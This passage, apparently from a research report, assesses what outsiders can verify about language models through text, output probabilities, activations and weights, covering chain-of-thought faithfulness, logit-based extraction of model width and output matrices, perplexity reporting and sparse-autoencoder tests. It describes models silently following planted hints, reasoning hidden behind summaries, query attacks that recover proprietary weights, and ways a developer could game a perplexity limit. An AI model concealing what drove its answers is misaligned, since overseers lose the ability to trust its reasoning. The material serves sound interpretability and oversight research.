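Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer, and Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, found that the model acknowledged relying on the hint in its reasoning in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not strongly related to model size. Models acknowledged the hint in 35.5 percent of cases when it was presented as their own earlier answer, compared with 79.4 percent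 when it was presented as an answer key that someone had obtained without authorization.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent here, almost twice its earlier figure. As reasons for the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment and that the hosting service may have updated the model. The versioning problem can therefore affect even an open-weight model if researchers don't run it themselves.

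The choice of judge has a large effect on measured faithfulness. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got faithfulness rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 percent. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 replication by an automated research system at Redwood Research, got a result close to Anthropic's figure for DeepSeek-R1 when Claude 3 Opus judged the transcripts, but Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same transcripts much more faithful. Without correct labels, nobody can tell which judge is right, so a figure such as 39 percent depends on the model, the hints and the judge.

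All thirty models in the replication still followed some hints, although Anthropic had written that its recent models barely did so. Each was also more likely to acknowledge an incorrect hint than a correct one. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 after the researchers removed questions that a model could answer correctly on another try without the hint.

### Incomplete reasoning and false reasoning

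*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. The omission doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. Similarly, a person explaining a chess move may give real reasons but leave out a friend's suggestion.

A model also has little need to write about a hint like "the answer is A", because it can use the hint without any intermediate steps. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested harder clues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). One clue gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The questions were mathematics problems that the models had failed to solve without clues. Lucky guesses were unlikely because the models had to write a number.

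Among 21,272 responses where the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. METR's standard was lower than Anthropic's, since reasoning that worked through the clue could pass even if it didn't include where the clue came from. METR also needed an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably.

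METR then gave the questions and reasoning, without the clues, to another model and asked it to detect whether the solver had used one. The detector caught 99.3 percent of the responses where the solver had used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2 percent of those where it had not. It was therefore about 137 times as likely to clear a response when the solver had not used a clue as when it had (0.962 / 0.007). Clearance is thus strong evidence that the solver did not use a clue, at least for this kind of influence and these tests.

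*LLM CoTs remain monitorable* found a similar split between easy and hard hints. All the models it tested followed simple hints without saying so, at rates 3 to 38 percentage points above how often they chose the same answer with no hint. With complex hints, the rate at which they followed the hint fell to near that baseline.

For interpretability, this suggests that a chain of thought is good evidence about steps that are too long for the model to do without writing, but poor evidence about the features and circuits that compute each token. For example, a model can answer "Paris" without writing any reasoning, in which case the text doesn't show how it reached the answer.

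Researchers can test how much a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young summarizes, shortened, paraphrased and inserted mistakes into Claude's reasoning, and found that the effect on the answer varied substantially by task. *Thought Branches* (2025) restarts the reasoning from different points and compares the resulting answers, which can show whether a hint acts early, late or as a slight bias that builds up throughout. Both methods work on text, but they require an interface that accepts edited reasoning.

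### Summaries in place of the reasoning

Outsiders can no longer run most of these experiments properly on the leading closed models, because they can't see the raw reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary, and newer Claude models omit it unless the user asks for it. Asking for the reasoning in the reply may lead to a refusal. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking* also describe summaries.

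If a summary of a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint, the model may have left it out or the summarizer may have dropped it, and a reader who has only the summary can't tell which. This also affects the 38-point figure that *LLM CoTs remain monitorable* reports for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI doesn't release that model's raw reasoning.

The final answer is a poor substitute for the reasoning trace. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 percent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

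### Claims about features, circuits, development and data

For a *feature* claim, replies can show that a model distinguishes two things. If it reliably answers "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy, and no other component supplies the answers, then something in its activations must differ between the two prompts. Replies can't show that the difference is a single direction or that it appears at layer 12. If the model's replies never differ between two concepts, the claim that it uses a feature to separate them is weaker, but the feature may exist without affecting any reply the investigator has seen.

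Text output can refute a *circuit* claim that predicts particular answers, such as the claim that a model recalls sums from memory, but it can't show which layers or attention steps produce those answers.

Replies from one finished model provide almost no evidence about claims of *development*, such as when a circuit formed. An outsider could compare successive versions and find that a skill appeared between two releases, but the developer may have changed the training data, the system prompt and the tools in the meantime.

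Text output supports some *data attribution* claims better than others. If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, that can be strong evidence that the passage was in its training data. But replies alone can at most suggest that the passage contributed to some other behavior, and can't show how much. Asking the model where it learned something doesn't solve this, because it may just name the kind of source that people usually cite.

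## What output probabilities add

Logit access shows how much probability a model gave to tokens that do not appear in its reply. Suppose a model gives a one-token answer a probability of 1 in 1,000. Someone with text-only access who asks the question 1,000 times still has a 37 percent chance of never seeing that answer. Someone with logit access might read its probability from a single query. Charnock and colleagues list this reduction in random variation as a benefit of giving evaluators log-probabilities.

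How much an outsider learns depends on which numbers the service returns. Full logits give a score at each position for every token in the vocabulary, often around 100,000. A top-k list gives log-probabilities for only the k most likely tokens. If k is 20 and the 20th token has a probability of 0.2 percent, the outsider knows that every unlisted token has at most 0.2 percent, but can't tell whether a particular one has a probability of 0.1 percent or one in a billion.

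Some services have also scored text that the user supplies, returning the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 have a joint probability of 0.09. Tests of whether a text was in the training data often start from such scores. If a service returns probabilities only for its own replies, users cannot score a text of their choice.

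### Comparing two sentences

Linguists often test a rule with a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect:

- The keys to the cabinet are on the table.
- The keys to the cabinet is on the table.

The verb should agree with "keys", but the nearest noun is "cabinet". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would give "is" the higher probability. If a model instead gives "are" 6 percent and "is" 2 percent, and shows a similar preference on hundreds of similar pairs, the nearest-noun account is wrong for that model. The ratio of the two probabilities also shows how strong the preference is. A tester could change "cabinet" to "cabinets" and see whether the ratio rises, which would suggest that the nearest noun still has some influence.

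Asking the model which sentence is grammatical tests whether it can answer questions about grammar, which it may have learned to do from textbooks. It could answer correctly and still favor "is" when it writes. A base model could instead predict text accurately but answer questions poorly. Hu and Levy compared the two methods in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) and found that prompted judgments were generally the worse measure of what models had learned about language. Michaelov and colleagues likewise regard comparing probabilities as the most reliable way to investigate whether a model can generate grammatical text.

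They also give the example of a doctor who uses a model for diagnosis and would want to know how probable the second and third candidates are. Percentages that the model writes in its reply are no more reliable than its other statements of confidence. Reading the distribution directly is also difficult, because "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same diagnosis and the model divides the probability between them. A tester would have to add up the probabilities of the different wordings.

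### Why logits reveal a model's width

A minimal pair tests a claim about behavior. Full logits also reveal one fact about the model's structure, the length of its internal vectors.

The last step of a transformer multiplies a fixed matrix W by the final hidden vector h:

z = W h

If the vocabulary has V entries and h has d numbers, W has V rows and d columns, so every list of logits is a weighted sum of the same d columns. These lists span at most d dimensions however many prompts an outsider tries, even though each contains V numbers.

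Take a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two:

| Token | Row of W | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | h₁ |
| Rome | (0, 1) | h₂ |
| a | (1, 1) | h₁ + h₂ |
| the | (1, −1) | h₁ − h₂ |

Three prompts might produce these results:

| Hidden vector | Logits (Paris, Rome, a, the) |
|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 2) |
| (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, −1) |
| (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 3) |

The third list of logits is the first minus the second. An outsider who sees only the right-hand column can notice this, and will find that every further list is also a combination of the first two. Only two lists are therefore independent, which matches the value of d. In a real model, rounding errors make the lists slightly independent, so researchers look for the point where the additional dimensions become negligibly small.

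A token's log-probability equals its logit minus an unknown constant, log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is the same for all tokens but differs between prompts. This constant can add one dimension, so the lists of log-probabilities span at most d + 1 dimensions, or three in the example. Subtracting the log-probability of "Paris" from the other three removes the constant. The first two prompts then give (−2, 1, −1) and (1, 2, −2), and the third gives (−3, −1, 1), which is again the first minus the second.

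The logits do not determine W and h separately. For any invertible d × d matrix G,

W h = (W G)(G⁻¹ h)

so a model with output matrix WG and hidden vectors G⁻¹h would produce the same logits. For claims about features, this has a mixed result. Full logits cannot show that two concepts have perpendicular directions in the final vector, because G can change the angle. They can show that a concept is readable from the final vector by a weighted sum, because any weighted sum of h is also a weighted sum of G⁻¹h. This applies only to the last vector before the output. The vector after layer 12 stays out of reach.

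### What researchers recovered from commercial models

Two teams applied this argument to commercial models in 2024. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole output matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada (width 1,024) and babbage (width 2,048), for less than $20 in queries. They recovered each matrix only up to a change of coordinates such as G. They also found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which they did not publish, and estimated that recovering its full matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI approved the work in advance and helped confirm the results, so these are among the few structural claims by outsiders about closed models that the developer has checked.

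In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. OLMo 2 7B has the same width, but the two models may differ in size because one could have more layers or larger ones. They also proposed using the space that a model's logits span as its signature. Because that space depends on W, a change in it would show that the provider had updated those weights, even if the model's name stayed the same. This would partly solve the versioning problem for anyone with enough of the logits.

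After hearing from Carlini's team, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the data for the calculation harder to collect. Charnock and colleagues still cite the result as a security risk of grey-box access. A provider that wants to keep its architecture secret has a reason to withhold full logits, but doing so also prevents harmless tests that use them.

Most interfaces that return output probabilities now give them only for a short list of likely tokens. In 2025, OpenAI's interface could return up to 20 alternatives per position for models that answered without a reasoning stage, and Google had a similar option for some Gemini models. Anthropic's interface had no such option. Support varies by model and providers have changed it before, so anyone planning a study has to check the exact model version. Michaelov and colleagues know of no recent closed model that returns the full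 distribution or scores a token of the user's choice. Without either, an outsider can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" only when both appear in the list.

### Low rank across prompts and continuations

The width argument concerns a single next token. Golowich, Liu and Shetty asked in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) whether something similar holds for longer stretches of text.

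A model's logits can be arranged in a large table with a row for each prompt and a block of columns for each possible continuation. Each block holds the logits for the token that would follow the prompt plus that continuation. The width argument limits the rank of each block, the number of linearly independent rows, to the model's width d. For the whole table, the limit is d times the number of continuations. With 100 continuations and a width of 4,096, that is 409,600, which doesn't restrict a table with 10,000 rows.

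Golowich and colleagues nevertheless found that a low-rank table approximates the real one well in a wide range of language models. They used this to generate a response to one prompt from a weighted combination of the model's outputs on other prompts, including unrelated and nonsensical ones. Their follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, proves that an efficient algorithm can learn any model with approximately this structure by querying its logits.

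Logit access is enough to test the low-rank claim, because the claim is about the function from text to logits. If it is true of one model, it is true of any other that gives the same logits for every text, so it does not establish how the model works inside. "Learning" a model here means reproducing its output probabilities, and the reproduction could differ internally from the original, as the two |x| networks differ from each other.

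### Loss at different positions in a text

Models usually predict the end of a long document better than its beginning, because the earlier text provides information about what comes next. People call this in-context learning, although the weights do not change. An outsider who can get the model's probabilities for text they choose can measure it without seeing any activations.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), used a simple score, the average loss at the 500th token minus the average loss at the 50th. If the losses are 2.0 and 2.4, the score is −0.4, and the typical probability of the correct token is about 49 percent higher at the later position (e^0.4 ≈ 1.49). The average has to cover many documents because any one document may have an easy word at position 500. A stricter version scores the same token twice, once with 499 tokens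 before it and once with only the last 49 of those.

The loss may fall because the model copies names that appeared earlier, or because it narrows down the topic, the language or the author's style. A tester can isolate copying by writing a sequence of random tokens and then repeating it. The second copy can be predicted only from the first, so a much lower loss there shows that the model uses the first copy.

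Even then, the test does not identify the components that do the copying. They could be induction heads, which are parts of attention that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. A model with recurrent layers might produce the same curve by carrying recent tokens forward in its running summary. Distinguishing between these explanations requires reading and changing the model's activations.

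### OpenAI's perplexity figures

Outsiders cannot compute such losses for the leading closed models, but OpenAI published some of its own in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a series of log-perplexity measurements and argued that developers should use the metric in shared safety standards. Log-perplexity is the loss averaged over the tokens of a text, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026).

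The series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each model before post-training, on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The typical probability the models gave to the correct token therefore grew by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 17 percent a year in the second.

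The figures are most useful for testing claims about where improvements came from. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives several of them next to scores on Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index:

| Model | Log-perplexity of base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
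| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points in capability but have almost the same log-perplexity. This is good evidence against the claim that better pretraining produced most of the gain, and suggests that reinforcement learning and written reasoning did. By this measure, GPT-4.5 has a better base model than o3, but its capability score is lower. The test text is code, however, so o3's base model might have improved at something else. GPT-4o and o1 have equal losses, as one would expect if they shared a base model, but this doesn't show that they do.

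When Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in December, he noted that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Pachocki had acknowledged much the same. Mint's *Explained* lists the limits he named, including that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity, and that nobody knows how low the loss could go because some of the text is inherently unpredictable.

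Comparisons between the two companies are even weaker. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of their loss curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data in its own units.

Even within OpenAI's series, the units may have changed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that the figures might not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose a file has 250 tokens under the old tokenizer and an average loss of 0.9 per token, for a total loss of 225. If the new tokenizer splits the file into 225 tokens and the total loss stays the same, the average rises to 1.0, although the model predicts the file as well as before. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would avoid this. The article also mentions Toby Ord's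 worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. It expresses doubt about this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

Outsiders cannot settle either question by repeating the measurement, because they do not have the test files or the base models. They also have only one average loss per model. With the loss for each token, they could have plotted loss by position or seen which kinds of code account for the sudden improvement. The 13 points are separate models rather than checkpoints of one run, so they cannot show when a circuit formed.

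If developers agreed to limits based on perplexity, they would have a reason to manipulate it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter "Z", so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but for subtler ones they might have to read the training algorithms and datasets, or train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all the companies. Scoring base models on it would require only the probabilities of chosen text, while the checks for manipulation would require parts of full-run access.

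## Testing claims about features

The feature claim from the France example, that one direction at layer 12 represents the country under discussion, may mean any of four things, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Access needed | Test | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the country from the activations | Activations for labeled texts | Fit a probe on some texts and try it on others | The probe fails on new texts |
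| The model uses this information | Ability to change activations | Change the direction and measure the output | The output stays the same, or a random direction has as large an effect |
| The label "country" is right | Activations for texts that the tester picks | Predict from the label where the feature will be active | The feature is active on unrelated texts or inactive on texts that fit |
| The feature is a natural unit of the model, not a product of the method | Enough activations to rerun the method, and weights to compare with random networks | Rerun the method with other settings and on networks with random weights | The feature disappears, or equally good ones appear without any learning |

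### Reading a property with a linear probe

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To find out whether layer 12 contains information about France, a researcher runs the model on many texts and labels each one as being about France or not. The researcher then fits a list of weights w and a number b so that the score

s = w · h + b

is positive for texts about France and negative for the rest. Here h is the activation vector at a chosen token. Logistic regression, the usual fitting method, turns the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The language model itself does not change.

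Researchers should test the probe on different kinds of text from those used to fit it, because it may be detecting something that merely accompanies the property. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect prompts from users who meant harm. Their harmful and harmless examples came from different collections, and a probe could tell them apart by formatting, such as brackets at the end, until the team removed those differences.

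Even a probe that passes does not show that training gave the model the feature, as the experiment with random copies of BERT showed.

### Information that the model does not use

Suppose a toy model's last vector has two coordinates. The first, h₁, is 1 if the prompt is about France and 0 if it is about Italy. The second, h₂, is 1 if the prompt is a question and 0 if it is a sentence to complete. The model computes the logit of "Paris" as 4h₁.

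| Prompt | (h₁, h₂) | Logit of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | (1, 0) | 4 |
| What is the capital of France? | (1, 1) | 4 |
| The capital of Italy is | (0, 0) | 0 |
| What is the capital of Italy? | (0, 1) | 0 |

A probe with the score h₂ − 0.5 identifies the questions perfectly, but h₂ has no effect on the "Paris" logit. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model uses the form of the prompt to produce "Paris".

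Steering can reveal the mistake. It adds a multiple α of a direction d to the activation vector:

h ← h + αd

For the question about France, h is (1, 1). Steering with d = (0, 1) and α = −1 changes it to (1, 0), and the logit stays at 4. Steering with d = (1, 0) and the same α changes it to (0, 1), and the logit falls to 0. So the model uses the first coordinate, but not the second, to compute this output. The result covers only the output the researcher measured, and others might still depend on h₂.

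Steering can also mislead if the direction comes from a badly trained probe. Suppose the researcher fitted the "question" probe only on the French question and the Italian statement, whose vectors are (1, 1) and (0, 0). Both coordinates separate these two examples equally well, so standard logistic regression weights them equally. Subtracting (1, 1) from the vector for the French question lowers the logit to 0, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the "question" direction matters. Training the probe on all four prompts would have prevented this.

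In a real model, a large enough push in almost any direction disrupts the output, so researchers should also try pushes of the same size in random directions. They can instead swap in values that the model computed for a different prompt. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses the RAVEL benchmark, which, for example, replaces parts of the representation of "Paris" with the corresponding parts for "Tokyo". If the edit changes only the country, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

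### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only properties that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder produces a long list of candidate features from unlabeled activations. The method relies on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, with only a few active at a time. Leaving out a constant term, the autoencoder approximates each activation vector x as

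x ≈ x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction the autoencoder learns, and each z is a non-negative number giving that direction's strength in x. Researchers often call the learned directions latents, to distinguish them from whatever features the model really has. The autoencoder has many more latents than x has dimensions. For Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight Google model, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents, 32 times the model's width.

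In the standard version, training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The autoencoder could use thousands of latents for every vector if there were no penalty, and it could set every z to zero if there were no reconstruction error. Each direction has length 1 because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

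The penalty can make the autoencoder merge features. For x = (3, 1), latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1) have strengths 3 and 1, giving zero error and a penalty of 4λ. A single latent along (3, 1) also gives zero error, but its strength is √10, so the penalty is only about 3.16λ. If two features always occurred together in this ratio, training would favor the merged latent, even if later layers used the two separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the broader point that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate features that always occur together.

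Newer designs limit the number of active latents instead of penalizing their total strength. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k strongest latents, while a JumpReLU autoencoder sets a latent to zero below a learned threshold. Both would still favor the merged latent here, because it uses one active latent instead of two.

### Checking the label

An autoencoder's latents come without descriptions, so researchers usually have another language model write them. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 texts that strongly activated a latent and asked for a short description. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate the latent. The description's score was the share of correct predictions. Half of the texts activated the latent, so guessing would score about 0.5.

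A label can pass this test and still be too broad. Suppose a latent labeled "France" activates only on texts about Paris. Those texts will all fit the label, and few of the random texts that don't activate it will mention France. A text about Lyon would expose the error, but only if the tester can run the model on it.

A latent can also miss cases because of feature absorption. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe a latent for words that start with L, which may stay inactive on "lion" because a separate latent for "lion" activates instead. Someone who used the first latent to find L-words would miss some of them, even though its label looked right.

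Average label scores can hide bad latents. Smith and colleagues point out that sampling latents uniformly gives little weight to a latent that is active very often but makes no sense. If nine latents score 0.9 and a tenth scores 0.5, the plain average is 0.86. If the tenth accounts for 90 percent of all activity, the average weighted by activity is only 0.54.

### Natural units and random seeds

If an autoencoder finds the units a model uses, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find them too. Paulo and Belrose tested this on Pythia 160M by training two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the same text in the same order. The two differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

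Researchers paired each latent in one autoencoder with a counterpart in another so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a pair as shared if the similarity was at least 0.7 both for the directions that detect the latent and for those that reconstruct the activation, and if matching by either set of directions gave the same pair. Only 42 percent of latents were shared, and only 30 percent in a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B.

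Some of the unshared latents were meaningful. One had the label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which scored 0.865, but its closest counterpart had a similarity of 0.10. Paulo and Belrose found that larger autoencoders agreed less. This is evidence against the explanation that the model has more real features than one autoencoder can hold and each run finds a different selection, because larger autoencoders should then agree more. Even with nine seeds, about 35 percent of latents appeared in only one run. Longer training increased the overlap, so some of the disagreement may come from stopping too early.

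Agreement between autoencoders also depends on their design. Those with the older penalty on total strength agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier work on GPT-2, which used smaller autoencoders of the older kind, found over 90 percent of latents shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly states in its subtitle that functional behavior does not guarantee feature reproducibility.

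### Networks that have learned nothing

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoders trained on Pythia models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, to autoencoders trained on random versions of the same models. One random version was the checkpoint saved before the first training step. In others, random numbers of similar size replaced the trained weights. The label scores and reconstruction measures were similar for trained and random networks in many settings, especially with larger models.

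In random networks, each latent tended to respond to one token or a few at every depth, whereas later layers of trained networks had latents that responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against treating a good label score as proof that a feature was learned, but it doesn't show that autoencoders find nothing learned in trained models. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve patterns in its input text, which the autoencoder then captures correctly.

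Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. In one baseline, the directions d stayed at random values throughout training. In a milder baseline, the directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction.

| Measure | Fully trained | Directions allowed to move slightly | Directions fixed at random |
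|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| RAVEL score (BatchTopK) | about 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 |

The milder baseline also got an average label score of 0.88, against 0.90 for full training. But a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, so these directions are not purely random, and the fixed ones did clearly worse on both measures in the table. The result still weakens the case for treating a successful edit as proof of a natural unit. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, RAVEL can often find a combination that makes the edit, even if none of them corresponds to anything the model uses.

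The true features of a real model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. Some features were common and others rare, as in real text. Four autoencoder designs each reconstructed about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent and the other three recovered almost none. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features, at least when the features occur independently, as they did here.

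### Comparison with simple probes

Researchers can also test whether autoencoders help with a practical task. If latents match the concepts a model uses, a probe trained on only a few latents should avoid fitting accidental patterns and work better on unfamiliar text than a probe trained on the whole activation vector.

Smith and colleagues tested this by detecting harmful intent from the activations of a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The test prompts included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) of kinds absent from the probes' training data. Ordinary linear probes performed almost perfectly. A single autoencoder latent couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained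 on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

The failure may mean that the autoencoder missed a harmful-intent feature, or that the model has no such single feature and the linear probe combines many others. The linear probe's success doesn't show that its direction is a natural unit.

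Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison on 113 classification tasks. For each task, they used validation data to pick the best method, once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without. Under ordinary conditions, autoencoder probes were picked for 14 tasks, but including them as an option slightly lowered average performance on the test data. The probes also gave no consistent advantage when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled.

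### What defenders of the method reply

One reply is that autoencoders are for discovering concepts, while a probe needs someone to name the concept first. Peng and colleagues make this distinction in the title of their 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites. On this view, Smith and colleagues tested autoencoders on the wrong task. Smith and colleagues' own work offers some support, because autoencoder latents led them to the misleading brackets. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also reveal faults in datasets.

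Steering has also produced positive results. Conmy and Nanda (2024), in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, found a single latent for anger in GPT-2 XL that steered the model better than an existing anger direction. Their results for weddings were mixed.

Another reply is that the tests are at fault. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a final judgment on the method. They say a design that clearly beat their random baselines would give stronger evidence of real features. Researchers have also changed the method to fix particular faults. Smith and colleagues thought that Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and specific latents together, had made substantial progress on absorption. But in the artificial data, Matryoshka was one of the three designs that recovered under a tenth of the features.

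Smith and colleagues also argue that an imperfect description of a model may be good enough to debug it, and they doubt whether a true set of concepts exists. This is probably the best defense of using autoencoders, but accepting it means dropping the claim that their latents are natural units. Someone who finds a "deception" latent could still use it as a lead, but would need to intervene on it to show that the model uses it.

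### What Gemma Scope 2 lets outsiders repeat

Smith and colleagues made basic autoencoder research a lower priority after their results, but Google DeepMind released a large collection of autoencoders in December 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the collection covers all sizes of the open-weight Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and building it required storing about 110 petabytes of data. It includes autoencoders for every layer of the base and chat models, and transcoders, a related tool for studying circuits.

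*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* illustrates steering with a "pirate" set of features, which makes the model talk about plundering treasure instead of saying that it has no personal preferences. This pair of replies is only a demonstration, but an outsider with the weights and the autoencoder can try other prompts and steering strengths, compare the results with steering along random directions, and look for texts on which the "pirate" label fails. The announcement recommends autoencoders with about 262,000 latents for most work of this kind.

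Outsiders can also repeat a version of the seed test. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists autoencoders trained from additional random seeds for four layers of each model, at one combination of size and sparsity. DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the first Gemma Scope had started from the same seed. Latents that matched across layers in that release might have matched only because of the shared seed.

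The base-model autoencoders are harder to retrain exactly because Google trained them on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining data, which it has not released. An outsider can train new ones on public text. Korznikov and colleagues needed only about 12 hours on one A100 processor for each of theirs, or about $24 at two dollars per processor-hour. But if the new latents differed from Google's, the different text might be why. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality, so outsiders can repeat Google's measurements without settling whether the latents are natural units.

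### Recorded activations, feature viewers and weights

A developer could share evidence about features without releasing its model, either as a file of recorded activations or through a website that displays features. Neuronpedia, which hosts the demonstration of Gemma Scope 2, is a website of this kind. These options support fewer tests than weight access:

| Claim | Recorded activations | Feature viewer | Full weights |
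|---|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the property | Yes, on the recorded texts | Only through the features it displays | Yes |
| The model uses it | No | Only if the site offers steering | Yes |
| The label is right | Only on the recorded texts | Yes, if the site accepts new text | Yes |
| The feature is a natural unit | Seed test only | No | Both seed and random-network tests |

Recordings are useful for the seed test because training an autoencoder requires only activations, but the files are large. Korznikov and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. Storing the activations for that many tokens from one layer of Gemma 2 2B would take about 2.3 terabytes at two bytes per number. The developer also decides which texts to record, so an outsider who suspects that the "France" latent responds only to Paris can't check unless the recorded texts mention other French places, such as Lyon.

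Readers can check a feature's explanation without programming by using a viewer that accepts new text. Smith and colleagues report that when someone types an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, some of the active latents don't fit a crisp explanation. Stored examples alone are much weaker evidence, because the publisher chose them.

The public has none of these three for the leading closed models. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that regulators increasingly expect proof of internal properties, but independent examiners lack the weights and activations that probes and interventions require.

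### What frozen weights leave open

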